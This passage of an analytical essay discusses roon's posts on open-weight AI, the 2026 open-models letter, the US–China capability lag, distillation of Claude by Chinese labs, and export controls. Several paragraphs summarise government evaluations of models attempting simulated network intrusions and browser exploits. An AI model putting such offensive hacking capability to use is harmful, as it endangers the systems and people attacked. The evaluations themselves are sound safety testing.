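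In response to the auditing argument, Mowshowitz passes on a simpler answer from the researcher Neil Chowdhury, who suggests that labs could let outside researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights. The weights might still leak, but publishing them would guarantee that they get out.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter after it first appeared. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) named Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. OpenAI's signature may not reflect its full position, since Latent Space relayed a New York Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had quietly lobbied for restrictions on open models, especially Chinese ones.

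Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic's statement calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights are open. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation of American models. Like roon, he treats compute as the source of power and open weights as a side issue.

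Amodei's second concern is misuse, which roon's post doesn't mention. Amodei thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce that risk, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders, because he fears that an attacker could make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

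Alexander found the statement ambiguous. Much of the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei didn't say what should happen to them then. If the tests are to have any effect, a model that fails would have to stay private, which would amount to a ban on the strongest open models.

### roon's posts in July 2026

No post by roon about gpt-oss, or about Kimi K3 by name, has turned up, but he did write about open models in general that July, more harshly than in January 2025. Another user had predicted that open-weight AI would prove "genuinely dangerous" and cause a string of disasters. roon agreed and wrote that nobody could consistently be both "agi pilled and pro open source". "AGI-pilled" means convinced that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work. He added that this had been obvious since "ilya" wrote about it in "2015 or whatever".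 He probably meant a January 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI.

Mowshowitz agreed with roon's main point but thought roon had overstated it. Someone can expect very powerful AI and still support open models up to some level of capability. Amodei's statement is an example of that position, and Alexander's essay is a looser one.

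In the July post, roon now accepted that open models could be dangerous, which fills the gap Mowshowitz had found in the January post. The two posts are compatible if a few copies are enough to do serious harm but far too few to give ordinary people much influence. In that case, open weights would bring the danger without the equality their supporters hope for. roon hasn't combined the two claims this way himself.

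He also mocked the campaign around the letter, which his own employer had signed. In one post he called it a "coordinated campaign run by billionaires" that borrowed the language of online shaming. In another he wrote that so many corporations "meekly signing petitions" only made Anthropic look cool. Both posts are about the campaign's style and don't address the letter's arguments.

Around the same time, roon reposted a claim by Joshua Achiam, who was leaving OpenAI, that intelligence will hit a physical ceiling and "then raw compute decides who wins". The claim closely resembles roon's own view from 2025, though a repost isn't an endorsement. If every model reached the same ceiling, their owners would differ only in how many copies they ran. Mowshowitz doubted that this would happen, because whoever reached the ceiling first could use the lead to stop everyone else.

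Another of roon's July posts is harder to fit with the red herring argument. He wrote that progress in algorithms "vastly outstrips humanity's compute buildout" and speeds itself up. A weights file contains much of the benefit of better algorithms. If algorithms improve that much faster than the supply of chips grows, the newest weights are worth more relative to the machines that run them, and it matters more whether a lab gives them away.

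## The spread of AI capability and the contest between the United States and China

In April 2026 roon came back to the subject of commoditised AI in a more hopeful mood. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Roon*. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Europeans discovered most of the new technology of the early modern period, but it spread everywhere within a few centuries.
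2. Science then produced better ways to communicate, so later discoveries spread faster.
3. AI speeds this up again, because AI systems "explain themselves and help you build them".
4. The ability to train powerful models is therefore "self commodifying". A handful of labs whose AI improves itself won't run away from everyone else.
5. The public should therefore capture almost all the benefits of superintelligence.

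The history in the first step is less comforting than roon suggests. European technology took a few centuries to spread, and in that time Europeans used it to conquer much of the world, so a temporary lead can have lasting results. AI methods spread in months, which gives a leader much less time, but a superintelligent system might not need much time to have lasting effects.

The third step is true of published methods, since anyone can ask a chatbot how reinforcement learning works and get usable code, but it is less true of methods that labs keep secret. Someone who knows how to train a model also needs the chips to do it.

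### Who gets the benefits

In January 2025 roon had written that free weights distribute power to the compute-rich. The two posts are consistent if knowledge spreads and chips don't. Thousands of people might then know how to build a superintelligence while a few companies own the machines that can run one. But it is then unclear why the public would capture the gains instead of the owners of the chips. roon doesn't explain this, so the possible answers below are interpretation.

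He may have been thinking of competition. Suppose an AI can do a job worth $100 to a customer, using $1 of chip time. A lab without rivals might charge $80. If ten companies can do the job equally well, they undercut each other until the price is close to $1, and the customer keeps nearly all of the $100. The price stays that low as long as there is enough chip time for everyone willing to pay $1. If there is only enough for a tenth of the jobs, customers bid the price up, and the owners of the chips collect the amount above $1.

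Cowen's one caveat is about this kind of scarcity. He wants looser constraints on the supply of energy and land, which data centres need in large quantities, so that the benefits can spread more widely.

The record of past inventions supports roon's view. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers, largely through lower prices. But most people live on their wages, and earlier inventions left them plenty of paid work. A superintelligence that did nearly all work might not leave enough, and lower prices do little for people with no income.

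The two posts may also be about different subjects, power in January and benefits in April. People could get excellent, cheap medicine from AI and still have no say in what its owners do.

### How soon China matched o1

DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and less than seven weeks after the full o1. DeepSeek seems to have needed much less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

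R1 matched o1 on only some tests, though. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 137 for o1-mini and 143 for o1. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models gives R1 a score of 139. DeepSeek's May 2025 update still fell slightly short of o1, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in late July with 145. By this measure, a Chinese lab took four months to match o1-mini and more than seven to match o1.

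From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14 months. Every model at the top of the index was American.

### Estimates of the lag in 2026

Most careful estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months:

- **Four months:** the average distance between the best open and the best closed models on the same index from January to May, according to Epoch AI. The best open models were mostly Chinese.
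- **Four to seven months:** the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for open models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
- **Six months:** the median guess for Kimi K3 by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, with four as the minimum.
- **Eight months:** the estimate for DeepSeek V4 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used its own combined measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

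Other reports described a much smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied heavily on Arena, where K3 came first in front-end coding, a narrow skill that users judge by voting on how well they like the result. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. A gap in scores is a poor measure of how many months China is behind, because scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models.

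A lag measured in months can also mislead, because the pace of progress changes. From late 2024 the top score on Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag equalled about 8 points. In 2026 the lag was four months but still equalled 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough, because one figure compares countries and the other compares open with closed models, but it suggests that the followers were about as far behind in ability as before and that the leaders were improving faster.

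The gap is wider on long, difficult tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

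Two months later the situation had changed. Willison (2026) quotes a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, took over a program's execution in 4% of trials. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, did so in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor had never succeeded. On that one benchmark, a rare and dangerous skill had spread to a Chinese lab in under six months, which is good evidence for roon's claim.

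roon did write about Kimi K3 by name that July. He declared that "the era of the chinese labs being far behind is over" and thought K3 at least equal to the best public models. People would have to think differently, he wrote, now that they could no longer count on a margin over their competitors. He also expected users to find K3 somewhat less useful in practice than its scores suggested. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that last point but thought the first came close to jumping the gun. He also noticed that roon had limited the comparison to public models.

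### Copying and distillation

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can try to invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI doubts that inventing or copying methods closes much of the gap. Invention takes compute, because labs spend more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Rich labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

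AI advances can be copied quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones.

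Distillation mostly transfers capability from the leader to the follower. The follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. This saves compute because a model in reinforcement learning has to find good solutions by itself, usually after many failures, and the leader has already done that search.

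Distillation doesn't take much text. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax, another Chinese lab, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even 100 billion is less than 1% of the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

Distillation has limits. R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled version scored 72.6% on AIME, not far below R1 itself, but the smallest version scored only 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many tasks probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

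On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. According to Fudan University (2026), Anthropic presented this as a threat to national security and used it to argue for chip export controls. OpenAI gave similar warnings. By July both companies were pressing the US government to act, and officials were threatening sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

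Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of getting banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

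The public evidence suggests that K3 was partly distilled from Claude. One tester found that it claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. A model could pick up that habit from Claude's answers on the open web, but Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of K3's success, if nowhere near all of it. He also passes on the explanation that K3 is weak at hacking because Claude refuses most hacking requests, and so would have given Moonshot few examples to learn from.

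Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in stopping this. But if they are right about its scale, the spread of AI is less automatic than "self commodifying" implies. Part of it depends on the leading companies selling access to their best models, which they could stop doing.

### If AI does the research

The main argument against roon is that a lab whose AI does its research could widen its lead. Suppose a follower is always six months behind, and AI makes the leader's research four times as fast. The six-month gap then equals two years of progress at the old pace. The follower also speeds up once its own AI is good enough, but by then it is much further behind in ability.

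AI that can replace the best human AI researchers may be close. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every forecaster in the update now expects such AI to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. In April, Epoch AI had expected this speedup to become important within a few years and said it could widen the gap even if everyone's share of compute stayed the same.

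Later that month Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. The estimates above of how far China lags all exclude such models, so the real gap may be larger. Unreleased models are also a problem for the third step of roon's argument, because only a lab's own staff can use them to learn how they work, and rivals cannot distil them.

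roon could answer that secrets leak when staff change jobs, and that followers can use last year's models to speed up their own research. The roughly constant 8-point gap also supports him, since a runaway lead should have begun to widen it. But that evidence comes from public models and ends in May 2026, before most of the acceleration that the AI Futures Project has in mind. roon himself wrote in July that progress in algorithms speeds itself up, which is where the argument for a runaway lead begins.

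### Sanctions, tariffs and export controls

roon has written little about governments. When he mentioned harsher sanctions on Nvidia's foreign sales in January 2025, he was guessing at what traders believed and gave no view on whether such sanctions would be wise.

In his other post from that week, roon observed that Trump's threat of tariffs on Taiwanese chips "didn't move overnight markets at all". He wrote that either investors didn't believe the threat or they had already taken it into account on the Monday, while people online were blaming DeepSeek for the crash. Mowshowitz thought at the time that investors had partly expected the threat, but that a probable bluff couldn't explain a fall of 17%. roon's second explanation also works only if investors reacted to the tariffs before Trump's speech. Again, roon didn't say whether he wanted the tariffs.

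No post by roon for or against export controls has turned up either. His premises could support controls, because if knowledge spreads by itself and chips don't, chips are the main thing a government can still withhold. But someone who took "self commodifying" literally might conclude that controls are pointless.

McGuire (2025) argued for controls in testimony to Congress. He called limits on chipmaking equipment America's most decisive technological leverage over China, because nobody can make advanced chips without that equipment. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, argues that to enforce controls, the US should track chips after they leave the country. Kratsios's story about Thailand, if true, shows why. US policy has since partly moved the other way. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased the rules for some advanced chips, partly so that the US could profit from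 the sales, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Sceptics point out that Chinese labs caught up despite the controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap shrank from between 12 and 14 months to two or three as controls tightened. Its current figure is lower than most estimates, and the gap might have narrowed sooner without the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* reported that Sam Altman also doubted controls would be enough, since China might build its own factories or find workarounds.

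Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said the gap with the US may be widening.

Controls may also have encouraged the release of open weights. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by July 2026, suggested in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted that the Chinese government allows such releases mostly because it underrates how powerful AI will become. He also suggested a lesser reason, that China lacks the chips to run the models for customers.

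Mowshowitz supports export controls, but in January 2025 he warned of a panic like the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear missiles. He feared that a similar mistake about China would push the US into building superintelligence as fast as possible, with no plan for controlling it. In July 2026 he complained that Washington was still drawing such conclusions from single benchmarks whenever a strong Chinese model came out.

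By November the concern in Congress had shifted to Chinese models inside American companies. The Record reported on a study by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, rather than ban them outright, and to build up American open models as a replacement. Companies chose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, so American replacements would have to match them on all three.
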